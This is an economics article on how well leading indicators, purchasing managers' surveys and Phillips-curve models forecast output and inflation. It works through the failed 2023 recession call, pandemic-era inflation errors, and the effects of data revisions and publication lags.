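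The PMI averaged about 47 in 2023, and at that level Koenig's equation for GDP since 1983 gives growth of 2.0 percent. Actual growth was nearly 3 percent, so the equation was about 1 point too low, much less than its standard error for a single quarter. For manufacturing output, a PMI of 47 implies growth of 0.3 percent, and American factory output was roughly flat. Anyone who treated 50 as the border between growth and recession would have predicted a very long recession. The GDP equation was two decades old and had never included a services survey, but it did rather well in a year when the Conference Board expected a recession.

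The yield curve was also inverted, meaning that short-term interest rates on government debt were above long-term ones. The ten-year Treasury yield was below the two-year yield from July 2022 until early September 2024, the longest such inversion on record. The leading index uses the gap between the ten-year yield and the overnight federal funds rate. In monthly averages, the ten-year yield was below the federal funds rate from December 2022 to the end of 2024, at times by about one and a half percentage points. Some version of an inverted curve had come before every American recession since 1970.

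Because the yield spread enters the leading index as a level, the index could keep falling in 2024 without new bad news from the bond market. In January 2024, for example, The Conference Board attributed the index's fall to the yield spread and shorter hours in manufacturing.

### Was something missing from the index?

Of the ten leading components, four come from manufacturing, three from financial markets, and one, building permits, from housing. Only claims for unemployment insurance and consumers' expectations cover the whole economy. None of the ten measures the output of services or government spending, so the index could miss an expansion led by services. The index did not cover several things that supported growth after 2022.

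Households had saved an unusual amount during the pandemic, when governments sent them money and there was little to spend it on. These savings helped them keep spending on travel, restaurants and health care while prices and interest rates rose. Federal, state and local governments increased their own spending in 2023. New federal subsidies encouraged companies to build factories for chips and batteries, and spending on factory construction roughly doubled between early 2022 and early 2024. The leading index includes permits for homes but not for factories.

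Investment in artificial intelligence later became important to GDP growth. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, calculated that spending on information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025. This figure overstates the spending's net contribution, because much of the equipment was imported and imports are subtracted from GDP. Furman also thought other spending would have been somewhat higher without the boom. The leading index reflected only part of this investment. Its capital goods component counts orders placed with American manufacturers, so it leaves out imported servers, software and data centre buildings. Share prices did respond to the boom, and according to The Conference Board, financial components accounted for all of the index's small rise in May 2026.

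A list like this is easy to draw up afterwards. If missing information explains the recession forecast, some series available in late 2022 should have pointed to growth in 2023 and been reliable in earlier cycles.

The build-up of household savings had no close precedent, so no one could have estimated from earlier recessions how fast households would spend it. The amount left was also uncertain. In August 2023, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimated that households would probably use up these savings within the quarter. In May 2024, using revised data, they estimated that the savings had lasted until March 2024. A forecaster who had added the earlier estimate to a model would have had another reason to expect a slump at the end of 2023.

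Forecasters with much broader information also expected a recession. Economists in the *Wall Street Journal*'s October 2022 survey put the chance of a recession in the next twelve months at 63 percent on average. In March 2023, Federal Reserve staff, who follow hundreds of series, including all those described here, projected a mild recession for later that year. These forecasters were wrong too, which suggests that the choice of ten components was not the main cause of the error.

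Services surveys are the most obvious candidate for the missing series, because they are timely and cover the sector that was growing. ISM's services index was below 50 in December 2022 but above it in every month of 2023. It fell below 50 in April and June 2024 and, very slightly, in May 2025. On the whole, it was a much better guide to GDP than the manufacturing index was with 50 as the dividing line between growth and contraction.

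S&P Global's services survey, unlike ISM's, indicated a contraction. Its index was below 50 from July 2022 to January 2023 and fell to 44.7 in December, the month in which the Conference Board predicted the recession, while GDP was growing at an annual rate of almost 3 percent. S&P Global's explanation, that ISM's panel may have missed a downturn in financial services, is reasonable, but its index would still have misled a forecaster who wanted to know about total output. The benefit of adding a services survey to the leading index in 2022 would therefore have depended on which survey was chosen.

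ISM's services survey also had a short track record. When Koenig wrote, it was only five years old and had no composite index, so he left it out. By 2022 it had covered three recessions, one of them caused by the pandemic, which is not much evidence for preferring it to an index with a 60-year history.

Broader data would have helped forecasters correct a mistaken recession forecast more reliably than it would have helped them avoid making one. Employment, unemployment claims and ISM's services index all showed during 2023 that the economy was still growing, so a forecaster using them could have abandoned the recession forecast several months before the Conference Board did. But in most earlier cycles, employment was also growing shortly before the recession, so a good employment report in December 2022 did not rule out a recession in the middle of 2023.

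### A different response to interest rates, or a slump in one sector

One rival explanation is that higher interest rates no longer reduced output as much, or as quickly, as they used to. The Federal Reserve raised its rate from almost zero in March 2022 to more than 5 percent by July 2023. Most American homeowners with a mortgage had a fixed rate for up to 30 years, and millions had refinanced when rates were at their lowest in 2020 and 2021. Many large companies had also issued long-term bonds at low fixed rates. These borrowers' interest payments therefore hardly changed at first, and those with cash in the bank earned more on it.

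The yield curve may also have inverted for a different reason this time. Long-term rates fall below short-term ones when investors expect the central bank to cut rates, usually because they think a recession is coming. In late 2022, inflation was about 7 percent, and investors expected it to fall enough for the Federal Reserve to cut rates without a recession, which is roughly what happened.

The Conference Board's forecasts were too low in December 2022, January 2024 and February 2024. These errors fit the explanation that the relation between the index and output had shifted and the forecasters had not adjusted enough. By Castle and Hendry's test, the first forecast is excusable, but the later ones are less so because GDP had by then been growing well for a year and a half.

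However, this explanation overlaps with the missing-information one. If fixed-rate debt weakened the effect of interest rates, then the leading index left out a relevant variable, the share of debt at fixed rates. Data on that share existed in 2022. To a forecaster who did not use them, the result looked like a change in the economy, which is the ambiguity that Hendry and Mizon describe. There is still no estimate, made with data from before 2022, of how much difference that share should make.

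The other rival explanation is that the indicators correctly signalled a slump, but only in manufacturing. When households switched back from goods to services after the pandemic, factory output stagnated, as the PMI implied, and manufacturing orders and hours fell. In past recessions, these declines had usually been part of a wider fall in demand, but this time total demand kept growing. Something similar had happened in 2015–16, when ISM's manufacturing PMI spent several months below 50 and no recession followed.

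The sector explanation accounts very well for the PMI and the four manufacturing components of the leading index, but not for the yield curve or consumers' expectations, which were among the components that lowered the index most. Explaining the yield curve seems to require a changed response to interest rates, and consumers' gloom probably had more to do with high prices than with the risk of losing their jobs. The sector explanation also makes the index's composition matter more. Because the index had four components from manufacturing and none from services, the Conference Board could not use it to tell a slump in one sector from the start of a general recession.

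### Ireland in the euro area's GDP

PMIs can also fail to track GDP when GDP changes for reasons that have little to do with most firms. In the first quarter of 2025, the euro area's GDP grew by 0.6 percent from the previous quarter, equivalent to about 2.4 percent a year, according to Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. In the second quarter, quarterly growth dropped to 0.1 percent, but S&P Global's composite PMI for the euro area averaged 50.4 in both quarters.

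Most of the difference came from Ireland, where several American drug companies have large factories. They shipped unusually large amounts of medicine to the United States before tariffs could take effect, and Eurostat estimated in June 2025 that Ireland's economy had grown 9.7 percent in a single quarter. Ireland accounts for nearly 4 percent of the euro area's GDP, so it contributed slightly less than 0.4 percentage points to the area's growth. Without Ireland, the euro area grew by about 0.25 percent, much closer to what a PMI just above 50 would suggest.

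The survey includes Irish companies, but a diffusion index could not have shown the jump, because only a handful of companies were involved and the index does not measure the size of their gains. The PMI was a better guide than GDP to how most European businesses were doing, but it was not enough to predict the official GDP figure.

In this case, a useful series was missing. American trade statistics for January 2025, published in early March, showed a surge in imports of medicines. A forecaster who had looked at them could have raised the forecast before the first estimate of euro-area GDP came out at the end of April. Adding that series to a regular model would be much harder, because Irish drug exports are little help in predicting euro-area GDP in most quarters, and a regression on past data would have given them almost no weight.

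## What the indicators say about inflation

When households and firms want to spend more, output and prices both tend to rise. When a war, an epidemic or a bad harvest disrupts supply, prices also rise, but output falls. So a forecaster who knows only that output is falling can't tell which way inflation will go. Leading indices and headline PMIs have this limitation because economists designed them to follow output. Other indicators contain more direct information about prices, but using it to improve inflation forecasts has proved surprisingly hard.

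### The same output, different prices

Let y be output and p the price level, both as percentage deviations from normal. Let d be the strength of demand and s the size of a supply disruption.

demand: y = d − p

supply: y = p − s

In the first equation, people buy less when prices are higher. In the second, firms produce more when prices are higher and less during a disruption. Solving the two together gives:

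y = (d − s)/2

p = (d + s)/2

| What happens | d | s | Output (%) | Prices (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong demand | 2 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Weak demand | −2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Supply disruption | 0 | 2 | −1 | +1 |
| Strong demand and a disruption | 2 | 2 | 0 | +2 |

Weak demand and a supply disruption both leave output 1 percent below normal, but prices fall when demand is weak and rise when supply is disrupted. Even a perfect GDP forecast would therefore not be enough to predict inflation. When strong demand coincides with a disruption, output is exactly normal, but prices rise more than in any other row.

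A forecaster could still regress prices on output and rely on the average relation. If d and s are independent, the slope of that regression is:

slope = (variance of d − variance of s) / (variance of d + variance of s)

The slope is 0.5 if demand varies three times as much as supply, zero if they vary equally, and −0.5 if supply varies three times as much as demand. A run of supply disruptions can therefore eliminate or reverse the relation between output and prices, even though both equations stay the same.

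### Which consumer prices each indicator leads

Housing makes up about a third of the American CPI, and other services about a quarter. Goods other than food and energy account for roughly a fifth, food for about 14 percent and energy for 6 or 7 percent. Most early price indicators cover goods, food and energy, which together make up less than half of the index. The leads in the table are approximate and vary considerably between episodes.

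| Indicator | Consumer prices it mainly leads | Usual lead | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMI input prices | Fuel, food and manufactured goods | Weeks for fuel, a few months for other goods | Rents and most services |
| PMI output prices | Goods, and some services if the survey covers them | Up to a few months | Rents |
| Supplier deliveries | Goods in short supply, such as cars in 2021 | Several months | Rents and most services |
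| Producer prices | Fuel, food and manufactured goods | Weeks to a few months | Rents, imports and changes in retailers' margins |
| Wages | Services that need a lot of labour | Uncertain, sometimes none | Energy, food and imported goods |
| Survey expectations | Inflation as a whole | The period in the question, often a year | Shocks that nobody expects |

ISM asks manufacturers about the prices they pay. S&P Global asks about costs and also about the prices firms charge, which are closer to what consumers pay because firms may absorb part of a rise in costs. Producer price indices measure the size of price changes, unlike the diffusion indices from these surveys, but the American one leaves out imports because it covers only domestic producers.

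Rents, which the indicators omit, can affect inflation more than everything the indicators cover. In December 2022, ISM's manufacturing price index was about 39, which means that many more firms reported falling prices than rising ones. Consumer prices for goods other than food and energy were only about 2 percent higher than a year earlier, but housing costs were about 7.5 percent higher and still accelerating. Most tenants' rents change only when they renew a lease, so rents on new leases tend to lead the CPI's measure of rent by about a year. Forecasters needed data on new leases to predict this part of inflation, and no PMI contains those data.

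Supplier deliveries are in one respect a better guide to prices than to output. Delays can come from strong demand or disrupted supply, and this ambiguity makes them less useful for predicting GDP, but both causes push prices up. In the equations above, p therefore depends on the sum of d and s. Even so, long delays can coincide with falling prices. In April 2020, factory closures caused long delays, but demand had also collapsed, and American consumer prices fell that month.

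Wages are a large part of the cost of services such as haircuts and nursing care. But workers also ask for higher pay after prices have risen, so wages follow consumer prices as well as lead them.

Some consumer prices respond to the state of the economy much more reliably than others. Stock and Watson (2021), in *Slack and Cyclically Sensitive Inflation*, find that the link is strong and stable for well-measured prices that depend mainly on domestic conditions, but weak or unstable for prices that are hard to measure or depend on world markets. They therefore constructed an inflation index that gives more weight to the responsive prices. The index shows more clearly whether a strong economy is pushing up prices, but households pay the other prices too, and a central bank that targets total inflation still has to forecast them.

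### Activity or prices: the 1999 tests

The Phillips curve is the tendency of inflation to rise when unemployment is low. It is named after the economist A. W. Phillips, who in 1958 found a similar relation between wages and unemployment in Britain. More generally, a Phillips curve forecast is any inflation forecast based on a measure of economic activity.

In *Forecasting Inflation*, Stock and Watson (1999) compared such forecasts with forecasts from 189 other indicators. Each model predicted American inflation over the next twelve months from past inflation and one indicator. For every month from 1970 to 1996, they re-estimated each model using only data from earlier months and then recorded its error.

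The table shows how much each indicator improved forecasts of CPI inflation. Each figure is the average squared error of a model with that indicator divided by the error of a model with past inflation alone, so a figure below 1 means the indicator helped. The published ratios use the unemployment model as the benchmark, so these figures were calculated by dividing one published ratio by another.

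| Indicator added to past inflation | 1970–83 | 1984–96 |
|---|---|---|
| Index of 61 measures of activity | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Purchasing managers' index | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Purchasing managers' new orders | 0.67 | 1.03 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Supplier deliveries | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Purchasing managers' prices | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| Producer prices of finished goods | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Manufacturing wages | 1.00 | 1.00 |

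The purchasing managers' price index, the only part of the survey about prices, did not help predict consumer prices a year ahead. The headline index, which includes no price question, reduced the average squared error by 41 percent in the first period, equivalent to a 23 percent reduction in RMSE. The likely reason is that input costs affect consumer prices sooner than demand does. Rises in input costs reach shops within a few months, so much of their effect is already in past inflation or will be over before the year ends. The price index may still help predict next month's inflation, which these tests did not cover.

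Producer prices, wages, interest rates, money and commodity prices did not improve inflation forecasts based on past consumer prices either. Supplier deliveries did in both periods, and in the second they were almost as useful as the index that combined 61 series.

By then, however, most of the benefit from activity indicators had gone. Forecasts using the headline purchasing managers' index had an average squared error only 2 percent lower than forecasts using past inflation alone, and adding unemployment made the forecasts slightly worse. Stock and Watson still concluded that Phillips curves, broadly defined, gave the most reliable forecasts. They also warned that they had tried so many indicators that a few would probably have done well by luck.

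### A simple rule that was hard to beat

Atkeson and Ohanian (2001), in *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?*, challenged that conclusion with a different benchmark. The no-change rule in the 1999 comparison repeated the latest month's inflation rate, which is very noisy, and its average squared error in 1984–96 was 2.44 times that of the unemployment model. Atkeson and Ohanian instead predicted that inflation over the next year would equal inflation over the past year. Averaging over a year removes much of the noise.

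Atkeson and Ohanian compared this rule's forecasts for 1984–99 with those from three kinds of Phillips curve. The first used only unemployment, the second added earlier values of unemployment and inflation, and the third replaced unemployment with an index of 85 activity indicators (Clement 2001, *The Magic's Gone*). Varying the inflation measure and the number of past values produced 264 versions. Their root mean squared errors ranged from 1 percent below the simple rule's to 94 percent above it (Stock and Watson 2008, *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts*).

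The Federal Reserve's staff did no better than the rule in 1984–96, although they had far more data and could use their judgement. Their RMSE was 1.01 times the rule's. D'Agostino and Whelan found a similar decline for private forecasters. In 1992–2001, both the Federal Reserve and commercial forecasters lost much of their earlier advantage over simple benchmarks, for output as well as inflation.

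Atkeson and Ohanian's explanation is that the relation between unemployment and inflation had weakened. In Clement's example, an unemployment rate of 4 percent implied that inflation would rise over the next year by about 1 percentage point on data for 1960–83, but by only a quarter of a point on data for 1984–99. Lansing (2002), in *Can the Phillips Curve Help Forecast Inflation?*, estimated the slope of the relation over successive 15-year periods. The estimates ranged from −1.17 to +0.05. A slope of −1.17 means that each extra point of unemployment lowered the predicted change in inflation by 1.17 points, while +0.05 has the wrong sign.

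Atkeson and Ohanian concluded that economists should stop looking for better Phillips curve models. That goes further than their evidence, which comes from one period and one horizon. According to Lansing's summary of their reply, Jonas Fisher, Chin Te Liu and Ruilin Zhou of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago confirmed the result for 1985–2000 but found that the Phillips curve did better than the rule in 1977–84 and at a horizon of two years. It correctly predicted whether inflation would rise or fall 60 to 70 percent of the time, whereas Atkeson and Ohanian had found their Phillips curve forecasts no better than a coin toss at this. The period from 1984 to 1999 also includes the late 1990s, when unusually fast productivity growth held inflation down despite very low unemployment. Statisticians had not yet measured that growth, so forecasters could not have allowed for it.

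Many Phillips curves replace unemployment with the output gap, the difference between actual output and what the economy can produce without overheating. In *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, Orphanides and van Norden (2005) found that gaps calculated with hindsight seem to predict inflation well, but that most of this ability disappears when forecasters have only the estimates available at the time.

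### Predictors that worked once

Share prices, interest rates and commodity prices reflect the expectations of investors with money at stake, so they might contain information that surveys and official statistics lack. In *Forecasting Output and Inflation* (2003), Stock and Watson tested these indicators along with measures of activity, wages and money in seven countries, using up to 73 candidate predictors per country. They compared the results for 1971–84 and 1985–99.

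The table gives some of their results for CPI inflation four quarters ahead. The figures are again average squared errors relative to those of a model based on past inflation alone.

| Forecast | Country | 1971–84 | 1985–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With growth in commodity prices | United States | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With growth in commodity prices | Canada | 1.12 | 0.91 |
| With growth in share prices | Japan | 0.86 | 2.64 |
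| With the inflation-adjusted oil price | United States | 2.81 | 0.86 |
| With capacity utilisation | United States | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| No change from the latest quarter | United States | 0.92 | 1.20 |
| No change from the latest four quarters | United States | 1.19 | 0.79 |

In the United States, commodity prices had an excellent record of predicting inflation up to 1984, but using them over the next 15 years would have made forecasts less accurate. In Canada, using them would have improved forecasts over the same period, although their record up to 1984 gave no reason to choose them. Share prices in Japan improved forecasts before 1985, but afterwards they did even worse than commodity prices did in the United States, more than doubling the average squared error.

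Oil was a major cause of American inflation in the 1970s, yet adding the oil price to the model nearly tripled its average squared error. This is probably because oil had been cheap and stable in the years before the first oil supply shock, so the data contained almost no information about how a large jump would affect consumer prices. A forecaster could have chosen the right variable and still given it a badly wrong weight.

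Measures of activity were the only group of indicators that usually improved inflation forecasts, though not everywhere. American capacity utilisation, the share of factory capacity in use, was one of the few predictors that worked well in both periods. The two no-change rules swapped rankings between the periods, so whether an indicator "beats a simple rule" can depend on which rule the researcher picked.

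Most of the improvements Stock and Watson found seem too large to be due to chance alone. But the samples are effectively small, because forecasts for overlapping years share most of their data. The years from 1990 to 2003 contain only 14 separate four-quarter periods. Todd Clark and Michael McCracken pointed out that the apparent failure of some output-gap forecasts after 1990 could be a statistical accident.

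### Why inflation became both easier and harder to forecast

US inflation was easier to forecast in 1984–2004 than in 1970–83, but it was harder to improve on a simple model based on past inflation. *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?* (Stock and Watson, 2007) measures inflation using the prices of everything in GDP. For forecasts four quarters ahead, the simple model's RMSE fell from 1.89 percentage points in the earlier period to 0.62 in the later one. The RMSE of a model that added unemployment also fell, from about 1.77 to 0.75, but its average squared error went from 12 percent below the simple model's to 48 percent above it.

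To explain this, Stock and Watson divided inflation into a trend and temporary noise:

inflation = trend + noise

trend = last quarter's trend + lasting change

They estimated how much the noise and the lasting changes varied in each period, and how much each contributed to forecast errors.

| | 1960–83 | 1984–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of lasting changes | 0.91 | 0.26 |
| Standard deviation of noise | 0.66 | 0.61 |
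| Average squared error four quarters ahead | 1.99 | 0.35 |
| Part due to later changes in the trend | 1.57 | 0.13 |
| Part due to misjudging the current trend | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Part due to later noise | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The noise hardly changed, and nearly all of the improvement came from a steadier trend, which left much less for an indicator to predict. Perfect foresight of later changes in the trend would have removed over three quarters of the average squared error before 1984, but little more than a third afterward. Unemployment and output had also become steadier, so they gave weaker signals.

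The same calculation explains why Atkeson and Ohanian's rule, which forecasts inflation as the average of the last four quarters, did so well. Suppose inflation was 2 percent for years and then 4 percent in the latest quarter. With a trend as volatile as in the 1970s, the best forecast puts about 75 percent of the weight on the latest quarter, which gives 3.5 percent. With the steadier trend after 1984, the weight is about 35 percent and the forecast is 2.7 percent. The rule gives 2.5 percent, which is close to the best forecast after 1984 but a point below the best forecast for the 1970s. It happened to suit the later period, and Stock and Watson warned against relying on any fixed rule in case inflation changed again.

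They did not establish why the trend became steadier. Better monetary policy is the obvious explanation, but they listed others, including changes in financial markets and smaller shocks.

In their 2008 survey, Stock and Watson added that Phillips curves forecast inflation well only in some periods. The curves did best at predicting the fall in inflation in the early 1980s, after unemployment had risen sharply. They also did fairly well around the 1990 recession but badly in the late 1990s. Stock and Watson asked what a forecaster should do on learning that unemployment is about to jump by two percentage points. Average results since 1985 imply ignoring the news, but they come from calm years and are weak evidence about a severe recession. Stock and Watson suspected that a practical forecaster would lower the inflation forecast anyway.

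Surveys of expected inflation have a better record than most indicators. Stock and Watson cite Andrew Ang, Geert Bekaert and Min Wei, who found that survey forecasts for 1985–2002 nearly always beat the best model based on past inflation. Ang and colleagues suggest that people may notice a change in the economy before it shows up in a regression that gives equal weight to ten or twenty years of data. Surveys lose that advantage when respondents miss the change, as most did in 2021.

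### The forecast errors of 2021 to 2023

In June 2021, the median Federal Reserve policymaker expected inflation of 2.1 percent in the fourth quarter of 2022, as measured by the price index of personal consumption expenditures (PCE), the measure the Federal Reserve targets. Inflation was almost 6 percent. In December 2021, European Central Bank (ECB) staff forecast that consumer price inflation in the euro area would average 3.2 percent in 2022, but it averaged 8.4 percent. ECB staff attributed most of their early errors to energy. The Bank of England estimates that energy also explains about half of its own error at the peak, which was more than 8 percentage points.

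In *What Caused the U.S. Pandemic-Era Inflation?* (2023), Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, tried to separate the causes of American inflation. Their model has equations for prices, wages, and short-run and long-run inflation expectations. Its inputs are energy prices, food prices, a measure of shortages based on internet searches, and the number of job vacancies per unemployed worker. According to NBER's *Unpacking the Causes of Pandemic-Era Inflation in the US*, they estimated the equations on data from 1990 to the start of the pandemic. They then simulated the effects of each shock from early 2020 to early 2023.

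Energy prices, food prices and shortages were the dominant causes of inflation, and tight labour markets mattered much less at first. But Bernanke and Blanchard also found that the effects of a tight labour market last longer, so wages accounted for a growing share of the remaining inflation as energy prices fell back and shortages eased.

Ten other central banks then applied the model to their own economies, and Bernanke and Blanchard (2024) summarised the results. They found that labour markets became tight almost everywhere but "played almost no role in the inflation takeoff" (quoted in Axios, *Top economists give clues on what's next for global inflation*, 2024). The similar pattern in so many countries makes it less likely that the result was due to something peculiar to American data.

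Demand may still have been important despite these findings. Bernanke and Blanchard say that commodity prices rose partly because total demand was strong, and that shortages arose when demand shifted towards goods whose supply could not keep up. In the equations at the start of this section, both d and s were high. The model takes energy prices and shortages as given, so it includes demand's effects on them in the energy and shortage effects. It also attributes part of inflation to what INET's *Bernanke and Blanchard's Obsession with the Wage-Price Spiral* describes as initial conditions, which include the equations' constants and productivity growth.

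The model is also not a forecast, because a forecaster running it in early 2021 would have needed to know energy prices, food prices and shortages for the next two years.

### What forecasters knew and what they could not know

Forecasters in early 2021 knew that the American government was giving households a great deal of money. Bernanke and Blanchard note that many of them, including those at the Federal Reserve, expected any resulting inflation to come mainly through the labour market. Employers would compete for workers, wages would rise, and prices would follow. Unemployment was still about 6 percent that spring, so this reasoning implied that inflation would take time to rise. The forecasters had the right information about demand, but its effects on inflation came mainly through other markets.

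Two ISM indices already showed that American manufacturers' costs were rising almost everywhere and that suppliers could not keep up. The supplier deliveries index reached 78.8 in May 2021, the highest since 1974, and the price index reached 92 in June, the highest since 1979.

But the same price index had been almost as high in June 2008, at 91.5. American consumer prices fell 1.4 percent over the following twelve months, because the financial crisis caused demand and oil prices to collapse. They rose 9.1 percent in the twelve months after June 2021. The high price index in mid-2021 was a good reason to expect inflation to stay high for some months, but past data were not a clear guide to the year after.

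European gas prices more than quadrupled during 2021, before Russia invaded Ukraine, and forecasters knew this. The ECB's staff included energy prices in their forecasts, but they based their assumptions on futures contracts, in which traders agree today on a price for later delivery. Those contracts implied that energy would soon become cheaper. The staff would have taken a risk by replacing futures prices with their own predictions.

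Forecasters in early February 2022 could not have known that Russia would invade Ukraine on 24 February. The Bank of England's February forecast, published three weeks before the invasion, was off by 5.05 percentage points for inflation four quarters ahead. Its May forecast, the first after the invasion, was off by 1.69 points at the same horizon. The smaller error fits the view that much of the February error came from events that had not yet happened, but it does not prove it, because the two forecasts have different target quarters and the Bank had learned other things by May.

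Over time, it became more reasonable to blame forecasters for misreading the labour market. By the spring of 2022, there were about two vacancies for every unemployed American, a record. A forecaster who used only the unemployment rate, which was about the same as before the pandemic, would have missed how tight the market had become. According to Bernanke and Blanchard's results, this mistake would have mattered little for forecasting the initial rise in inflation but more for forecasting how long it lasted.

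### Would measures of supply pressure have helped?

In January 2022, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York introduced the Global Supply Chain Pressure Index. It combines shipping and air freight costs with answers to PMI surveys on delivery times, order backlogs and stocks of materials from seven economies. To isolate supply, the economists removed the part of each series that changes in demand could explain before combining them. The index peaked in December 2021, so forecasters got it just as the pressure began to ease. But its components were public throughout 2021, so someone could have built a similar index a year earlier.

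Even with the index, a forecaster would have needed to know how much inflation to expect from a given amount of supply pressure, and the decades before 2020 contained few global disruptions from which to estimate this. Stock and Watson had the same difficulty in their 1999 study. Food and energy prices and the price controls of the 1970s clearly helped to explain inflation over the whole sample. But Stock and Watson left them out of the unemployment model because the coefficients were so imprecise for much of the period that adding them made the model's simulated forecasts worse.

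Even with better estimates, forecasters must still predict how long a shock will last. Robert Gordon's "triangle" model, which explains inflation by past inflation, unemployment and supply shocks, was among the most successful of the 1970s and 1980s. Stock and Watson report that when oil prices dropped in 1986, the model first failed to predict the fall in inflation and then predicted that the fall would last longer than it did. The model included the right variable, but its forecast also depended on a separate prediction of energy prices.

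Supplier deliveries are the best evidence that a measure of supply pressure can help forecast inflation, since they improved forecasts in both halves of the 1999 study. But they reduced the average squared error by only 19 percent in the first period and 9 percent in the second, far too little to remove errors like those of 2022. A forecaster using such measures in 2021 would probably have forecast higher inflation for the next few quarters and doubted that it would fall quickly. But predicting inflation of 8 or 9 percent would have required knowing what would happen to energy.

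### Tariffs and energy in 2025 and 2026

A tariff is an easier supply shock to forecast than a shipping crisis because the government announces its size. Suppose imports subject to a new tariff make up 10 percent of consumer spending, and the tariff raises their prices by 10 percent. The price level then rises by 1 percent. Twelve-month inflation is up to 1 percentage point higher for about a year and then returns to its old rate, although prices stay higher. If importers and shops absorb half the cost, the effect is half a percentage point. The forecaster knows the tariff rate but has to estimate how much of it sellers will pass on, and when.

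In December 2024, before the new American tariffs, the median Federal Reserve policymaker forecast PCE inflation of 2.5 percent for the fourth quarter of 2025. By June 2025, after the government announced them, the median forecast had risen to 3.0 percent. Actual inflation was a little under 3 percent. Most of the error in the first forecast therefore disappeared once policymakers knew about the tariffs, though other influences on inflation may have cancelled out by chance.

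ISM's price index was close to 70 in the spring of 2025, a sign of widespread cost increases. Twelve-month inflation in goods other than food and energy then rose from about zero in March to 1.5 percent in August. These goods make up only a fifth of the CPI, so the increase added about 0.3 points to total inflation. A forecaster who had used the price index to predict the whole CPI would have expected a much larger rise.

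Inflation forecasts for 2026 were too low. In December 2025, the median policymaker expected PCE inflation to fall to 2.4 percent by the end of 2026, but CPI inflation was 3.7 percent in September 2026. The CPI usually rises a few tenths of a point faster than the PCE index, which explains only a small part of the gap.

Forecasters in December 2025 could have calculated the direct effect of a rise in energy prices on inflation, but they could not have known the course of the war with Iran in 2026. With energy at 6 percent of the CPI, a 20 percent rise in its price directly adds 1.2 percentage points to inflation, before any effect on transport costs or food.

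## Publication delays, revisions and missing releases

Forecasters have to deal with late and provisional data as well as unforeseen events such as wars. Statisticians need weeks to measure what has already happened, and they often revise the figures afterwards. A study that tests an indicator on the revised figures can therefore make it look far more useful than it was at the time.

### One quarter's calendar

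The table shows when American figures for April 2019 appeared, in a spring without a government shutdown or a pandemic. Most of the dates come from the New York Fed's weekly *Nowcasting Report* (2019). Figures for May and June followed at similar intervals.

| Indicator | April 2019 figure appeared | Later revisions | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices, interest rates | Daily | None | What investors expect |
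| Regional factory surveys | 15 and 18 April | Seasonal adjustment only | How many local firms report a rise |
| ISM manufacturing PMI | 1 May | Seasonal adjustment only | How many firms report a rise |
| Employment | 3 May | Two monthly, then annual | Number of jobs |
| Consumer prices | 10 May | Seasonal adjustment only | Prices that households pay |
| Industrial production | 15 May | Monthly, then annual | Output of factories, mines and utilities |
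| Leading index | Third week of May | Monthly, with occasional rebuilding | Ten series that tend to turn early |
| GDP, second quarter | Late July | Two monthly, then for years | Total output |

At the end of April, a forecaster had market prices and two regional surveys for the second quarter, but no official figure for April's jobs, output or prices. The newest GDP figure was the first estimate for the first quarter, then four days old. By the end of May, the forecaster had April's figures for everything in the table except GDP. May's figures were available by the end of June. June's came out during July, the last of them days before the first estimate of second-quarter GDP.

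GDP is published later and revised more than market prices and surveys, but it measures output itself rather than expectations or the share of firms reporting a rise. Full figures for exports and imports in March 2019, for example, came out on 9 May, nearly two weeks after the first estimate of first-quarter GDP, so the Bureau of Economic Analysis had to make assumptions about some of them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes consumer prices within about two weeks and then changes little except the seasonal adjustment, so delays and revisions are a much smaller problem in forecasting inflation than in forecasting GDP.

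The leading index takes about three weeks to appear, although its financial components are available immediately. Even then, it is partly an estimate. Heij, van Dijk and Groenen (2009), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Real-Time Data*, explain that three of the ten components arrived a month later than the rest. The Conference Board waited for them until late 2000, when it began extrapolating them from their own recent values to publish the index a month sooner.

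### Why the version matters

A data vintage is the version of a series available on a given date. Croushore (2005), in *Forecasting with Real-Time Macroeconomic Data*, follows the figure for American output growth in the first quarter of 1977 through 27 years of vintages. The first estimate was 5.2 percent. The figure was as high as 9.6 percent in 1981 and 1982, and by 2004 it was down to 4.9 percent.

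Dean Croushore and Tom Stark assembled a large collection of data vintages at the Philadelphia Fed. Researchers had been announcing models that beat professional forecasters, but they had tested these models on revised data that the forecasters did not have. The collection has a separate column for each date, and its monthly vintages follow GDP through the advance, second and third estimates, according to *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (2026).

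Revisions change the latest figures that go into a formula, the coefficients estimated from past figures, and sometimes the choice of formula. Stark and Croushore applied the same simple method, which predicts output growth from its own past, to every vintage of the data. Its growth forecasts for the last quarter of 1975 ranged from 4.9 to 10.7 percent.

Revised data don't always give better forecasts, though. Over their full sample, Stark and Croushore found that forecasts of inflation were significantly more accurate with the latest data than with the data available at the time, but forecasts of output growth were not. The risk of overstating an indicator's accuracy is greater when people have revised it with its forecasting record in mind.

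### The leading index as forecasters saw it

In September 1974, the Commerce Department's leading index was still rising, with a few interruptions, and showed no sign of the recession that had begun ten months earlier. In the December 1989 version of the index, the downturn comes early enough to warn of the recession. Croushore attributes the difference partly to revised source data but more to changes the department made, after the failure, in how it built the index.

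Statisticians correct last month's factory orders because more firms have replied, regardless of whether the index predicted the economy correctly. The corrected figure includes information that arrived late. But the makers of an index use hindsight when they replace or reweight its components after it fails to predict a recession.

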